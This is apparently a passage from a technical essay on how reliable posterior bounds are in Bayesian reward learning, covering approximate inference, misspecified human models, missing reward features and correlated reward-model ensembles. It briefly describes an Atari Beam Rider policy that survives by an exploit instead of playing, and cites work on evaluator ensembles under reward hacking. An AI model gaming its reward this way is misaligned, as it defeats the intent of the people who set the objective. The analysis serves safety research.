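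Data preparation can also distort the posterior. Brown and Niekum found that frequently repeated state–action pairs could distort the likelihood, so they removed duplicates. This prevents overcounting, which would make the posterior too narrow, but it discards information about how often the demonstrator made each choice. For example, if someone goes around the grass nine times and crosses it once, only one action of each kind remains in the data, and the likelihood of those two actions is highest if the person has no preference between the routes.

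The accuracy figures also depend on which policy the bound is for. An optimal policy has a true loss of zero, and an upper bound on loss can't fall below zero, so the bound for an optimal policy always holds. Brown and Niekum made policies worse by changing their actions in up to 64 of the 81 states. After one demonstration, accuracy fell as the policies got worse for every bound except the one on the 99th percentile. After nine demonstrations, accuracy stayed above 95 percent even for the worst policies. The 98 percent average therefore applies to policies learned from perfect demonstrations, and many of those policies were probably close to optimal.

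### Approximating the posterior

Even with the right c, a computer can only approximate the posterior. A Markov chain moves in small steps and may take a long time to cross the region of plausible reward functions. Bayesian REX, the Atari method, uses a weight vector with 64 entries and a length of 1. For most games, each proposal adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every entry. Brown and colleagues run the chain for 200,000 steps, discard the first 5,000 and keep every 20th after that, which leaves 9,750 draws.

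If the posterior were flat over all directions, so that the chain accepted every proposal, consecutive retained draws would still have a correlation of about 0.98. The run would estimate the mean return about as precisely as 80 independent draws. The chain crosses a more concentrated posterior in less time, though rejected proposals slow it.

Slow mixing does the most harm when the evidence has two quite different explanations. A person may keep to a gravel path because they dislike grass or because they like gravel. If the chain starts among reward functions of one kind and never reaches the other, the tail will be missing one of the explanations. Brown and Niekum's margin for sampling error does not cover this. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a guarantee by Ramachandran and Amir that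 the chain mixes rapidly. Brown and colleagues are more cautious and list rapid mixing among the assumptions their bounds need to be safe.

Faster methods replace the posterior with a simpler distribution. The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution at the posterior's peak, using the curvature there to set the width. It works badly when the evidence limits a weight on one side only. Suppose the prior for the grass penalty g is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a demonstrator with c = 10 walks round one square of grass on a route that takes no longer. The likelihood, 1/(1 + exp(−10g)), nearly rules out clearly negative values of g but barely distinguishes a penalty of 1 from a penalty of 3. The posterior peaks at 0.34, where the fitted distribution has a standard deviation of 0.49. The Laplace approximation therefore puts the 95th percentile of the penalty at 1.13,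 but under the exact posterior the 95th percentile is 1.96, and the penalty exceeds 1.13 with probability 26 percent.

Variational inference approximates the posterior with the closest member of a family of simple distributions, which often treat the unknowns as independent. Suppose the demonstrations reveal the total reward of two places fairly well but not how it divides between them, so that their rewards have equal posterior variances and a correlation of −0.8. Under the usual measure of closeness, the best independent approximation gives each reward 60 percent of its correct standard deviation. For a new route that visits only one of the places, the nominal 5 percent quantile is then the 16 percent quantile of the exact posterior, so the bound is too optimistic. For a route through both, like the demonstrated one, the approximation ignores the negative correlation and overstates the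 spread. The nominal 5 percent quantile is then the exact posterior's 1.4 percent quantile, so the bound is too cautious.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests variational methods on 100 random 8×8 grid worlds. Simulated experts with a rationality of 2 gave five five-step demonstrations in each world. The paper uses 5,000 samples from ValueWalk, a Markov chain method by Bajgar and others, as the reference for comparison. AVRIL, a variational method by Chan and van der Schaar (2021), produced overconfident 90 percent intervals, and its average estimates were too close to the prior. Its results also depended heavily on λ, a parameter that ties the rewards to the Q-values. If λ is too low, AVRIL returns the prior, and if it is too high, the posterior collapses towards a single point. The paper's own method, QVIRL, matched ValueWalk's calibration.

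A designer who uses AVRIL therefore has to choose λ as well as a model of the demonstrator, and either choice can change the width of the posterior. QVIRL's result shows that a variational method doesn't have to be overconfident. But these intervals are for rewards, while the tail of a policy's return also depends on how errors in different states combine, as in the example with two places. The experts were also simulated, so a designer can't use the test to learn which c suits a real person.

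*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces the softmax formula with a likelihood estimated from training tasks whose reward functions are known. An action gets a high likelihood under R if demonstrators with similar reward functions took similar actions in similar states. As the training data and the new demonstrations grow without limit, the posterior concentrates on reward functions that predict the same behaviour as R*. The proof requires that the training tasks cover the space of reward functions well enough and that the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of R*.

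Concentration of this kind doesn't guarantee that a bound holds at its stated level. A posterior computed by counting every observation four times also concentrates on the truth, but its 5 percent bound keeps failing 21 percent of the time. The experiments in *KD-BIRL* measure policy loss and show how closely the posterior concentrates around R*, but they don't measure coverage. The paper treats a more concentrated posterior as better, a standard that would also favour a posterior that is too narrow. In its 2×2 grid world, AVRIL's distribution for one state was almost uniform when it should have been concentrated at zero. AVRIL can evidently be too wide in one setting and too narrow in another, so no fixed correction to α would work in both.

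### Uncertainty about the features

Bayesian REX samples only the last layer's weights, so its posterior depends on features that the rest of the network fixes in advance. Brown and colleagues first train the network on 12 ranked recordings of play. The network compresses what is on the screen into 64 numbers and is trained to use them to reconstruct the screen, predict what comes next, identify the player's action, estimate the time between two moments and rank the recordings. They then freeze these features and use a Markov chain to sample the last layer's weights w, with the Bradley-Terry formula at c = 1.

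That value of c implies a very reliable judge, because the formula compares totals over whole recordings. Two of the test policies for Beam Rider had mean posterior returns of 17.1 and 22.7, with game scores of about 481 and 703. The difference of 5.6 gives odds of 270 to 1 that a judge prefers the better one. The preferences in the Atari experiments came from the game score, so they contained no mistakes, but a person comparing two mediocre recordings could easily choose the worse one.

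The posterior also leaves out uncertainty about the features. The full variance of a policy's return is the average variance for a given set of features plus the variance of the mean return across sets of features. Bayesian REX includes only the first part. If retraining the network typically moved the mean return by as much as the posterior's standard deviation, the correct standard deviation would be 1.41 times the stated one. Without any bias, the return would then fall below the stated 5 percent quantile 12 percent of the time.

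Brown and colleagues ranked policies in five games, including Beam Rider and Breakout. For each game, they took four policies from different stages of training on the real score and added an idle policy, which always scored 0. The table compares the idle policy with the highest figures among the four trained policies.

| Game | Idle: mean | Idle: 5th percentile | Trained: highest mean | Trained: highest 5th percentile |
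|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 102.5 | −1557.1 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Breakout | 41.2 | 1.0 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Enduro | 245.9 | −31.7 | 526.2 | 192.9 |
| Seaquest | 2471.6 | 842.5 | 56.0 | 25.4 |
| Space Invaders | 18.8 | 3.8 | 150.5 | 63.8 |

The mean was enough to reject the idle policy in Enduro and Space Invaders, but the idle policy ranked first by the mean in Beam Rider, Breakout and Seaquest. By the 5th percentile, it fell to last in Beam Rider and second-last in Breakout, but was still first in Seaquest by a factor of 33.

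The posterior for Seaquest had too little probability in its tail. When Brown and colleagues added one ranked recording of the idle policy and ran the inference again, the idle policy's 5th percentile fell from 842.5 to −578.2. The possible reward functions therefore already included some that penalise idling, but the original posterior gave them less than 5 percent of the probability. The prior may have contributed. It excludes every reward function that gives the worst demonstration a negative return, which could favour small positive rewards per step. These would add up for the idle policy, which ran for 99,994 steps. The designer could correct the error only because someone had tested a policy that did nothing.

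Other tests gave mixed results. In a comparison of three Beam Rider policies, the 5th percentile correctly ranked a policy that used an exploit last, but it put the other two in the wrong order. The exploit was to survive by moving rapidly left and right between the enemies' lines of fire. That policy had a 5th percentile of 10.2 and scored 2.2 over 2,000 steps. A policy trained on the inferred reward had a 5th percentile of 38.1 and scored 649, while one trained on the real score had a 5th percentile of 19.5 and scored 2,135.

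In Space Invaders, a human player who hid behind a shelter and never fired scored 0 but had a 5th percentile of 39.0. A player who shot aliens in only two of the columns scored 315 but had a 5th percentile of 25.9. The hiding player had survived longer, and when Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps, the shooting player had the higher 5th percentile.

Approximations that need less computation also failed on some games. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of a network and treats the resulting spread as uncertainty. It gave the idle policy a higher 5th percentile than all four trained policies in Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest. An ensemble of five networks avoided this error in Seaquest, but in Beam Rider it gave the best of the four trained policies the lowest 5th percentile.

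All of these tests check how the bounds rank policies. The inferred returns and the game scores are in different units, so nobody can count how often the true return fell below the 5th-percentile bound. Brown and Niekum's driving test has the same limitation. After one demonstration of safe driving, their bounds correctly ranked a careful policy above one that ignored other cars, and placed last a policy that tried to hit them. A correct ranking requires only that errors in the bounds be smaller than the differences between policies, and these policies differed greatly. The careful one caused no collisions, while the worst averaged 43.

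### Deciding when a robot has seen enough

Trinh and colleagues use the bound to decide when a robot can stop asking for demonstrations. They define regret as the policy's loss divided by the loss of a random policy, so regret is 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for a random one. After each demonstration, the robot computes a bound on the 95th percentile of regret and stops if the bound is no higher than a chosen threshold between 0.1 and 0.5. A false positive occurs when the robot stops although its true regret is above the threshold.

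If the posterior were exact, at most 5 percent of stops would be wrong on average over the prior, no matter how often the robot checked, because the posterior probability would be correct for every set of demonstrations. An overconfident posterior makes the robot stop too soon. In the lawn example with varying k, a robot that assumes four times the true c needs only a quarter as many observations to reach any given posterior width.

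The rule worked well in simulations with optimal demonstrations, with an F1 score close to 1 at every threshold in both a grid world and a driving task. The F1 score is the number of correct stops divided by the sum of that number and half the number of errors, where errors are wrong stops and failures to stop. An F1 of 0.99 means at most about two wrong stops for every hundred correct ones. A simpler rule, which stops once the learned policy has stayed the same for several demonstrations, scored much lower.

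Trinh and colleagues then mixed in suboptimal demonstrations. The false positive rate stayed below 5 percent until about 20 percent of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and accuracy in identifying when to stop stayed above 95 percent until the share passed roughly 30 percent. The number of demonstrations the robot requested showed no clear trend as the noise increased, so the robot did not compensate by asking for more.

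Trinh and colleagues also ran a study with 11 people, whose demonstrations were suboptimal 14 percent of the time in the grid world and 8 percent of the time in the driving task. Both figures are below the 20 percent at which false positives became a problem in simulation, though people's mistakes may follow a different pattern. The robot stopped after seeing demonstrations in about a quarter of the states, over 60 percent fewer than in the simulations. They suggest that people chose more informative demonstrations than the simulator did. An overconfident posterior would also cause early stopping, and the two explanations are hard to separate because the study reports participants' ratings of the final policy rather than the rate of wrong stops. Those ratings averaged 4.3 out of 5 in the grid world and 4.2 in the driving task. For future work, the researchers propose a calibration stage that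 would estimate each person's reliability and set c accordingly before the robot starts to learn.

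## When the true reward function is not among the candidates

A calibration stage might find the right c for each person, but it can't fix a reward model that leaves out something the person cares about. Bayes' rule only moves probability among the reward functions in the hypothesis space. If R* is not one of them, its probability stays at zero no matter how many demonstrations there are, and the posterior settles on other reward functions.

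### Where the posterior settles

Each observation multiplies the odds between two candidates by the ratio of its probabilities under them. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly a candidate predicts. It is the average, over data from the true process, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the candidate's probability, and it is zero only for perfect predictions. Even if both candidates are badly wrong, when one has a divergence 0.01 lower than the other's, the odds in its favour after 1,000 observations are typically about e¹⁰, or 22,000 to 1.

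Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) prove in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* that, under certain conditions on the model and the prior, the posterior concentrates near the candidates with the smallest divergence from the true distribution. Statisticians call the closest candidate the pseudo-true value. In reward learning, it is the candidate reward function that best predicts the demonstrator's choices, but it may still give a very inaccurate value for a policy that the demonstrator never followed.

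The posterior's width can be wrong too. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, show that with n independent observations, the posterior for a single parameter approaches a normal distribution with variance 1/(nV), where V is the curvature of the KL divergence at its minimum. The estimate's variance across datasets is J/(nV²), where J is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood for one observation. For several parameters, the estimate's covariance is V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n, the "sandwich" covariance. In a correct model J equals V, so the two variances agree. Otherwise the posterior's standard deviation is s = √(V/J) times the correct one.

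In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, a model assumes that readings have a standard deviation of 1. If the real standard deviation is 2, s is 0.5 and the bound on the mean fails too often. If the real standard deviation is 0.5, s is 2 and the bound is far too conservative. A wrong width alone can't make a one-sided bound fail more than half the time, but bias can make it fail almost always.

These results apply quite widely. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proves a version for log-likelihoods that are concave in the parameters, without the usual smoothness conditions. The Bradley-Terry log-likelihood is concave when the reward is a weighted sum of features, so learning such a reward from comparisons meets the concavity condition. Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, proposes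 replacing the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same centre and the sandwich covariance. This generally improves inference about the pseudo-true value, but it corrects only s and leaves b unchanged.

Sometimes the posterior doesn't settle on the closest candidate. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted polynomials to simulated data. Each data point was, by coin toss, either a noisy reading around zero at a random position or a point at exactly (0, 0). The best available model was a flat line at zero, which had substantial prior probability. But the models assumed equal noise everywhere, and the points at (0, 0) had none. As data accumulated, the posterior moved to increasingly complex models that predicted much worse than the flat line. When they used only the noisy points, the same method predicted very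 well.

Grünwald and van Ommen trace the failure to averaging. A mixture of several bad candidates can assign the data a higher probability than the best single candidate does, and Bayes' rule then favours the mixture. With one model of fixed, high dimension, the posterior eventually recovered, but only with far more data than a correct model would need. Giving the likelihood less weight also restored good predictions. A reward model fitted to people's ratings might face similar data if raters agree perfectly about some items and differ widely about others, though Grünwald and van Ommen say the effect still needs study on real data.

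### More demonstrations, less coverage

When the posterior does settle on a pseudo-true value, its bound fails more often as data accumulates, as in the normal model. The table extends that example to a stricter α and more observations. The error in a single observation has standard deviation σ, the bias is 0.1σ, and the posterior has the correct standard error, σ/√n. The achieved level is then Φ(0.1√n − z), where z is 1.645 for a nominal level of 5 percent and 3.09 for 0.1 percent.

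| Observations | Achieved level, nominal 5% | Achieved level, nominal 0.1% | Average 5% bound minus true return | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13% | 0.5% | −0.23σ | 0.22σ |
| 100 | 26% | 1.8% | −0.06σ | 0.14σ |
| 400 | 64% | 14% | +0.02σ | 0.11σ |
| 1,600 | 99% | 82% | +0.06σ | 0.10σ |

A stricter α only delays the failure, because for any fixed α the failure rate approaches 100 percent as observations accumulate. The 5 percent bound fails more often than it holds after about 270 observations, and the 0.1 percent bound after about 955.

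Even then, the bound is on average at most 0.1σ too high. The harm therefore depends on the size of the bias, and a missing feature can make the bias very large.

### A feature missing from the model

A person carrying parcels to a house can take a paved path or a gravel path to the door. Only the paved path passes the window of a child who naps in the afternoon. The gravel path takes k seconds longer, where k is uniformly distributed between 0 and 8 depending on where the van parks. The person values quiet at 5, avoiding gravel at 1 and each second saved at 1, so the gravel path is better by 4 − k. They choose between the paths by the softmax formula with c = 2.

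A robot watches demonstrations for 100 days. It knows the value of time and the correct c, but its model has only one unknown weight, w, for walking on gravel. Gravel and quiet occur together in every demonstration, so the robot attributes the whole difference to gravel. It starts from a broad prior, and its posterior for w is roughly normal with mean 4 and standard deviation 0.2.

The household then lays a second gravel path, which also passes the child's window and takes one second longer than the paved one. According to the robot's model, the new path beats the paved one by w − 1, which averages 3 and has a 5th percentile of 2.67. Its true advantage is −2, because the path is no quieter, the person dislikes gravel, and the trip takes longer.

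Lowering α doesn't help, because the bound is still 2.38 at α = 0.001 and 1.80 at α = 10⁻⁹. The posterior probability that the new path is worse than the paved one is below 10⁻³⁰, so in practice the new path is better under every sampled reward function. CVaR at 0.05 is about 2.6, since the new path is also better under all the reward functions it averages over.

More demonstrations of the same kind can't reveal the error either, because the weight w = 4 reproduces the person's choice probabilities exactly, so its KL divergence from the truth is zero. For the same reason, the posterior's width matches the sandwich formula, and the model would pass a test on another thousand days of choices between the two old paths.

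Asking the person about the new path would expose the problem. The robot's model gives the person a 0.25 percent chance of preferring the paved path, but the true chance is 98 percent. But if the person chose the paved path and the robot simply added this answer to its data, it would treat the choice as a rare mistake and lower its average w only from 4 to about 3.9. The designer has to notice that the answer was very unlikely under the model. In the Seaquest test, one recording of the idle policy was enough to correct the posterior because the candidates already included reward functions that penalise idling. The robot's posterior can't be corrected this way because none of its candidates rewards quiet.

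### Which errors about the demonstrator are tolerable

A wrong model of how people choose can also leave the posterior without a suitable candidate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) consider a learner with unlimited data. The learner assumes that a rule f turns reward functions into behaviour, but the person follows a different rule g. The learner ends up with a reward function R_H that explains the observed behaviour under the wrong rule, so f(R_H) = g(R*), where R* is the true reward function. They work out when R_H is certain to have the same optimal policies as R*, and when it is certain to rank all policies in the same order.

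| Assumed demonstrator | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | If the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only if the person is a softmax chooser with a different c |
| Always optimal | Never | Never |
| Maximal causal entropy (reward plus a bonus for randomness) | No simple description | Only if the bonus has a different weight |

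The demonstrator in Brown and Niekum's noisy experiment, who acted at random 20 percent of the time, satisfies the condition for optimal policies. With unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the reward function, a softmax learner would therefore find a reward function with the right optimal policies. That reward function might still rank two imperfect policies wrongly, and comparing imperfect policies is a main use of a return bound.

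A return bound can be wrong even when the ranking is correct. If the assumed c is five times the true value, rewards one-fifth the size fit the same behaviour, so a return of −10 becomes −2. Demonstrations also can't reveal "potential shaping", which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, for any function Φ. Over a whole trajectory these terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the person's behaviour doesn't change. Unless the designer restricts the reward function, a claim that the return is at least 3 depends on the prior even after unlimited demonstrations. Shaping doesn't affect bounds on the difference between two policies' returns, or on Brown and Niekum's loss.

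Skalse and Abate found that none of the three standard models tolerates an error in the discount factor γ or in the environment's transition probabilities if the learner must recover exactly the right optimal policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that a nearly correct γ need not give a nearly correct ranking of policies, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022. They measure the distance between two reward functions by removing everything that has no effect on the ranking, scaling what remains to length 1, and taking half the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the same ranking, and 1 means the opposite one. However close the assumed γ or transition probabilities are to the true ones, some reward functions produce an error of about 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees) or more.

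This can happen when large rewards almost cancel. Suppose a person gains 990 on entering a room and loses 1,000 on leaving it one step later. With γ = 0.99 the two cancel exactly, so the person is indifferent to visiting the room. A learner that assumes γ = 0.95 has to fit this indifference with amounts that cancel at 0.95, such as a gain of 950 and a loss of 1,000. At the person's own γ, those amounts make each visit a net loss of 40, which could outweigh everything the person does care about.

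Skalse and Abate also prove that, under any continuous model of behaviour, two reward functions with nearly opposite rankings can lead to almost identical behaviour. For example, someone who barely cares about the outcome acts almost at random, and so does someone with equally weak but opposite preferences. With few demonstrations, a posterior should include both possibilities, and its 5th percentile would reflect that uncertainty. As demonstrations accumulate, a slight difference between real and assumed behaviour can determine which of the two the posterior concentrates on.

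These are worst cases over all possible reward functions. A designer may avoid them by excluding large cancelling rewards, but Skalse and Abate point out that this helps only if R* is still among the candidates.

### Small model errors and large reward errors

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion but start with a negative result. For any task with continuous actions, any dataset and any assumed model, they construct a demonstrator whose behaviour is as close to the model as desired in every state, and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones. The squared error in the inferred reward parameters is still more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidates.

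The construction changes the demonstrator's probabilities only at the exact actions in the dataset. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because actions almost identical to the recorded ones would have to be very improbable. They then prove a bound for better-behaved models:

E[ ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/κ) · E[ KL(true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour) ]

θ̃ is the estimate under the assumed model and θ* contains the true reward parameters. The bound requires the log-probability of every action to be strongly concave in the parameters, and κ is the minimum curvature. With κ = 1 and a divergence of 0.005, the bound allows an error of 0.1. A divergence that small is about what separates a fair coin from one that lands heads 55 percent of the time.

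Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself for particular human biases, but these bounds can be very loose. With five actions, rewards up to 1, an assumed γ of 0.90 and a true γ of 0.89, their formula bounds the divergence at 9.1. A model in which the person chooses uniformly at random has a divergence of at most ln 5, or about 1.6.

Their experiments support the optimistic view better than these formulas do. They simulated demonstrators in grid worlds who underestimated how often moves go wrong or discounted the future too heavily, and demonstrators in a lunar landing game who misjudged the engines or were still learning. In each case, small model errors led to small reward errors. They also recorded ten people playing the game, trained a policy to imitate them, and gradually moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards this policy. The reward error fell as the model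 became more accurate.

Each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, such as the reward for reaching the goal or the position of the landing pad, and the true value was among the candidates. The cancelling rewards in Skalse and Abate's proofs were therefore unlikely to arise. Skalse and Abate also object that distance between parameters is a poor measure of error, since two tiny reward functions with opposite signs are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. They add that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward function and leave open how often the concavity condition holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which the condition fails, and warn that relying on the bound in such a case could lead to catastrophically bad inference without anyone noticing.

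Neither pair of results deals with posterior quantiles. Hong and colleagues study point estimates and assume that the data can identify the reward function, while Skalse and Abate study what unlimited data can identify. In the normal model, both concern the bias b but not the width ratio s. If the return is a weighted sum of features, an error in the weights changes a policy's return by at most the length of the error times the length of μ(π). Small model errors can therefore be harmless when a designer compares policies with very different returns.

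Calibration is more demanding, because even when the posterior has the correct width, a nominal 5 percent bound has an actual level below 10 percent only if the optimistic bias is less than 0.36 posterior standard deviations. That standard deviation shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, so the same model of the person may be accurate enough after 25 demonstrations but not after 400.

### Adding the missing candidates

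The designer could enlarge the hypothesis space. If the household robot's model has weights for both gravel and quiet, the demonstrations show only that the two weights sum to about 4, and the prior determines how that total is split between them. The table gives the new gravel path's advantage over the paved one after the same 100 days, for normal priors with mean 0 and different standard deviations. The true advantage is −2.

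| Prior s.d., gravel | Prior s.d., quiet | Mean advantage | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Not in the model | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 5 | −0.8 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.0 | −4.8 |

Adding the feature restores the lower tail of the distribution. With a standard deviation of 5 for both weights, the bound falls from 2.7 to −4.8, so the robot has good reason to ask before using the new path. The bound remains tight where the demonstrations are informative. For example, the 5th percentile is still 2.7 for a gravel path that avoids the window and takes one second longer than the paved one.

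The wider bound can also be too pessimistic. If the person actually loved gravel and didn't care about quiet, the new path would be better by 3, but the data would look the same and the bound would still be −4.8. The bound also depends heavily on the prior. Of the four priors that include both features, only the two that allow a strong preference for quiet give a bound below the true value. Unlimited demonstrations on the old paths would change none of those four bounds by more than 0.1, so the choice of prior matters far more than additional demonstrations on those paths.

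A larger hypothesis space doesn't always give a more cautious bound. Under Brown and Niekum's scaling, adding 92 unknown features moved the 5th percentile of a one-feature policy almost to zero. The designer also has to think of the missing feature, or at least include candidates flexible enough to represent it.

In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, the economists Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2024) study how much can be learned from a misspecified model without naming what is missing. They assume unlimited data, so misspecification is the only source of uncertainty. With no limit on how wrong the model may be, any parameter value is compatible with any data. Within the class of priors they study, the posterior concentrates on the pseudo-true value only if the prior treats misspecification as negligible, and the posterior must still treat it as being as small as possible after the data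 show that the model is badly wrong. Small changes to the prior can destroy this concentration. A designer could instead assume a maximum size for the error, but the range of compatible values then gets narrower as the model fits worse.

Andrews and colleagues construct intervals that widen as the fit gets worse and require no maximum. The intervals have correct average coverage for the true parameter under priors in which errors in all directions are equally likely. The robot's one-feature model fits the choices between the old paths perfectly, so such an interval would shrink to the single value w = 4, although the true weight on gravel is −1. The preference for quiet changes each of those choices exactly as a larger gravel weight would, so it creates no misfit to widen the interval.

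## Ensemble members that make the same mistakes

A neural network can represent far more reward functions than the household robot's one-weight model. A designer might therefore train an ensemble of networks and hope they disagree wherever the data don't determine the reward, so that a low quantile across the members can replace a posterior quantile. But if all the members make the same mistake, they will agree, and the designer will take their agreement for certainty.

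### Why an ensemble is not a posterior sample

A Markov chain visits reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability. Training a network starts from random weights and reduces the loss until the fit stops improving, so each ensemble member ends near a peak of the posterior. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) describes the ensemble as approximating the true posterior with an average of spikes at local peaks. The share of members at each peak depends on how many random starts lead there, so it may not match the posterior probability around that peak.

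The starting weights strongly affect the ensemble's spread for the robot with separate weights for gravel and quiet, because its demonstrations fix only the sum of the two weights. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them keeps its starting value. If the designer draws both starting weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation 5, the members' estimates of the new path's advantage have a mean of 1.0 and a 5th percentile of −4.8, the same as under the exact posterior with that prior. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the 5th percentile is 0.9, although the true advantage is −2. If the designer adds the prior to the loss as a penalty, every member ends with the same weights, so the spread is zero.

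*Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022) names linear models as the exception in which ensemble members follow the posterior. The robot's model is linear in its weights, but its ensemble members match the posterior only if their starting weights come from the prior, and then only for the difference. All members agree exactly on the sum, although the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.2 for it. The starting weights of a large network come from a rule chosen to make training stable, not to describe what people might want.

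Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, derive both approaches from one optimisation problem. The task is to find the distribution Q over network weights that minimises

average loss under Q + λ · D(Q, P)

where P is a reference distribution and D measures how far Q is from it. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, D is the KL divergence and λ is 1, the solution is the Bayesian posterior with prior P. A standard ensemble drops the second term. Any mixture of equally good weight settings then minimises the objective, so nothing determines how much probability each setting should get. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a paper on El Niño forecasting, notes that even an infinitely large ensemble does not converge to the posterior.

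There are serious arguments in favor of ensembles. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) calls deep ensembles a form of Bayesian model averaging. As data accumulate, an ensemble collapses onto one hypothesis, just as a posterior does. Because its members reach several separate peaks of the posterior, it can also approximate the Bayesian average better than some methods that are called Bayesian. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) links ensembles to Bayesian networks through empirical Bayes, in which the data determine the prior as well as the posterior. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* points out that when the loss is convex in the prediction, the loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the members' average loss.

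These arguments mostly concern average predictions, for which a few good peaks may be enough, but a 5th percentile depends on how much probability lies in the tail. The proof that an exact posterior has the right average coverage also assumes that R* comes from the prior, and fitting the prior to the data doesn't justify that assumption.

### Putting the members on a common offset

Even a perfect set of members can give a meaningless minimum if their scores have different zero points. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding a constant C(x) to the reward of every answer to a prompt x therefore changes no preference probability, so training on comparisons doesn't determine C(x), and its value can differ between members. In this example, two of three members prefer answer B.

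| | Answer A | Answer B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Member 2 | 5 | 8 | B |
| Member 3 | 10 | 12 | B |
| Minimum of the raw scores | 1 | 0 | A |
| Minimum after centring each member | −1.5 | −0.5 | B |

Member 1 supplies both raw minimums only because its offset is the lowest, so the other two members don't affect the "cautious" score. Centring makes each member's two scores sum to zero, and the minimum then reflects how far below its own average each member scores an answer. Centring doesn't change how the mean ranks the answers, because each offset adds the same amount to both scores, so a designer who uses the mean may never notice the problem.

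*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) removes the free offset in the rewards by adding a small penalty to the training loss, η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², where y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers. This pulls the sum of the two rewards in each training pair towards zero. Reward models trained on ratings of single answers have no free offset, so they don't need the penalty.

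After this correction, zero means roughly the midpoint of the answers that people compared for that prompt. A 5th percentile above zero then indicates that the answer beats that midpoint, but the answer could still be poor. Members can also differ in scale. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, subtract one constant from each member's scores and divide by another, estimating both on separate data. They warn that one correction per member can leave offsets that vary by prompt and look like disagreement about the answers.

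### Shared error and disagreement

Once the offsets are gone, a member's score is the true value plus an error, and the error has two parts:

score of member j = true value + m + u_j

The shared error m is the same for every member, and u_j belongs to member j alone. Let σ² be the variance of one member's total error and ρ the correlation between two members' errors, so that m has variance ρσ² and each u_j has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging J members leaves m untouched and divides the variance of the rest by J:

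variance of the ensemble mean's error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J = σ²( 1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J )

With independent errors, the variance would be σ²/J. The effective number of members is the number of independent ones that would give the same accuracy:

J_eff = J / ( 1 + (J − 1)ρ )

This is the survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula for correlated samples. J_eff never exceeds 1/ρ, however many members the designer adds. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the same ceiling for the accuracy of a combined reward. By its formula, averaging five reward models that are each right 84 percent of the time gives 98.7 percent accuracy if their errors are independent. At ρ = 0.5, the same five reach 90 percent, and adding more members cannot raise accuracy above 92 percent.

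Disagreement among ensemble members measures only the part of their error that they don't share. The expected variance of the scores around their mean is (1 − ρ)σ²(J − 1)/J, which doesn't depend on m. Afrin and Shihab stress that members can therefore agree closely when their mean is badly wrong and disagree widely when it is accurate.

The achieved level of a percentile taken across the members follows from the same split. Suppose all errors are normal with mean zero and J is very large. The members' scores are then centred on the true value plus m, with standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ), while m itself has standard deviation σ√ρ. In the earlier formula for the achieved level, b is therefore 0 and s is √((1 − ρ)/ρ), which gives

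achieved level = Φ( −1.645 · √((1 − ρ)/ρ) )

The table also gives the rate at which the true value falls below the lowest of five members.

| ρ | J_eff, five members | J_eff, unlimited members | Achieved level of the 5th percentile, many members | True value below the lowest of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Unlimited | 0% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.2% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 | 5% | 17% |
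| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 17% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 29% | 35% |

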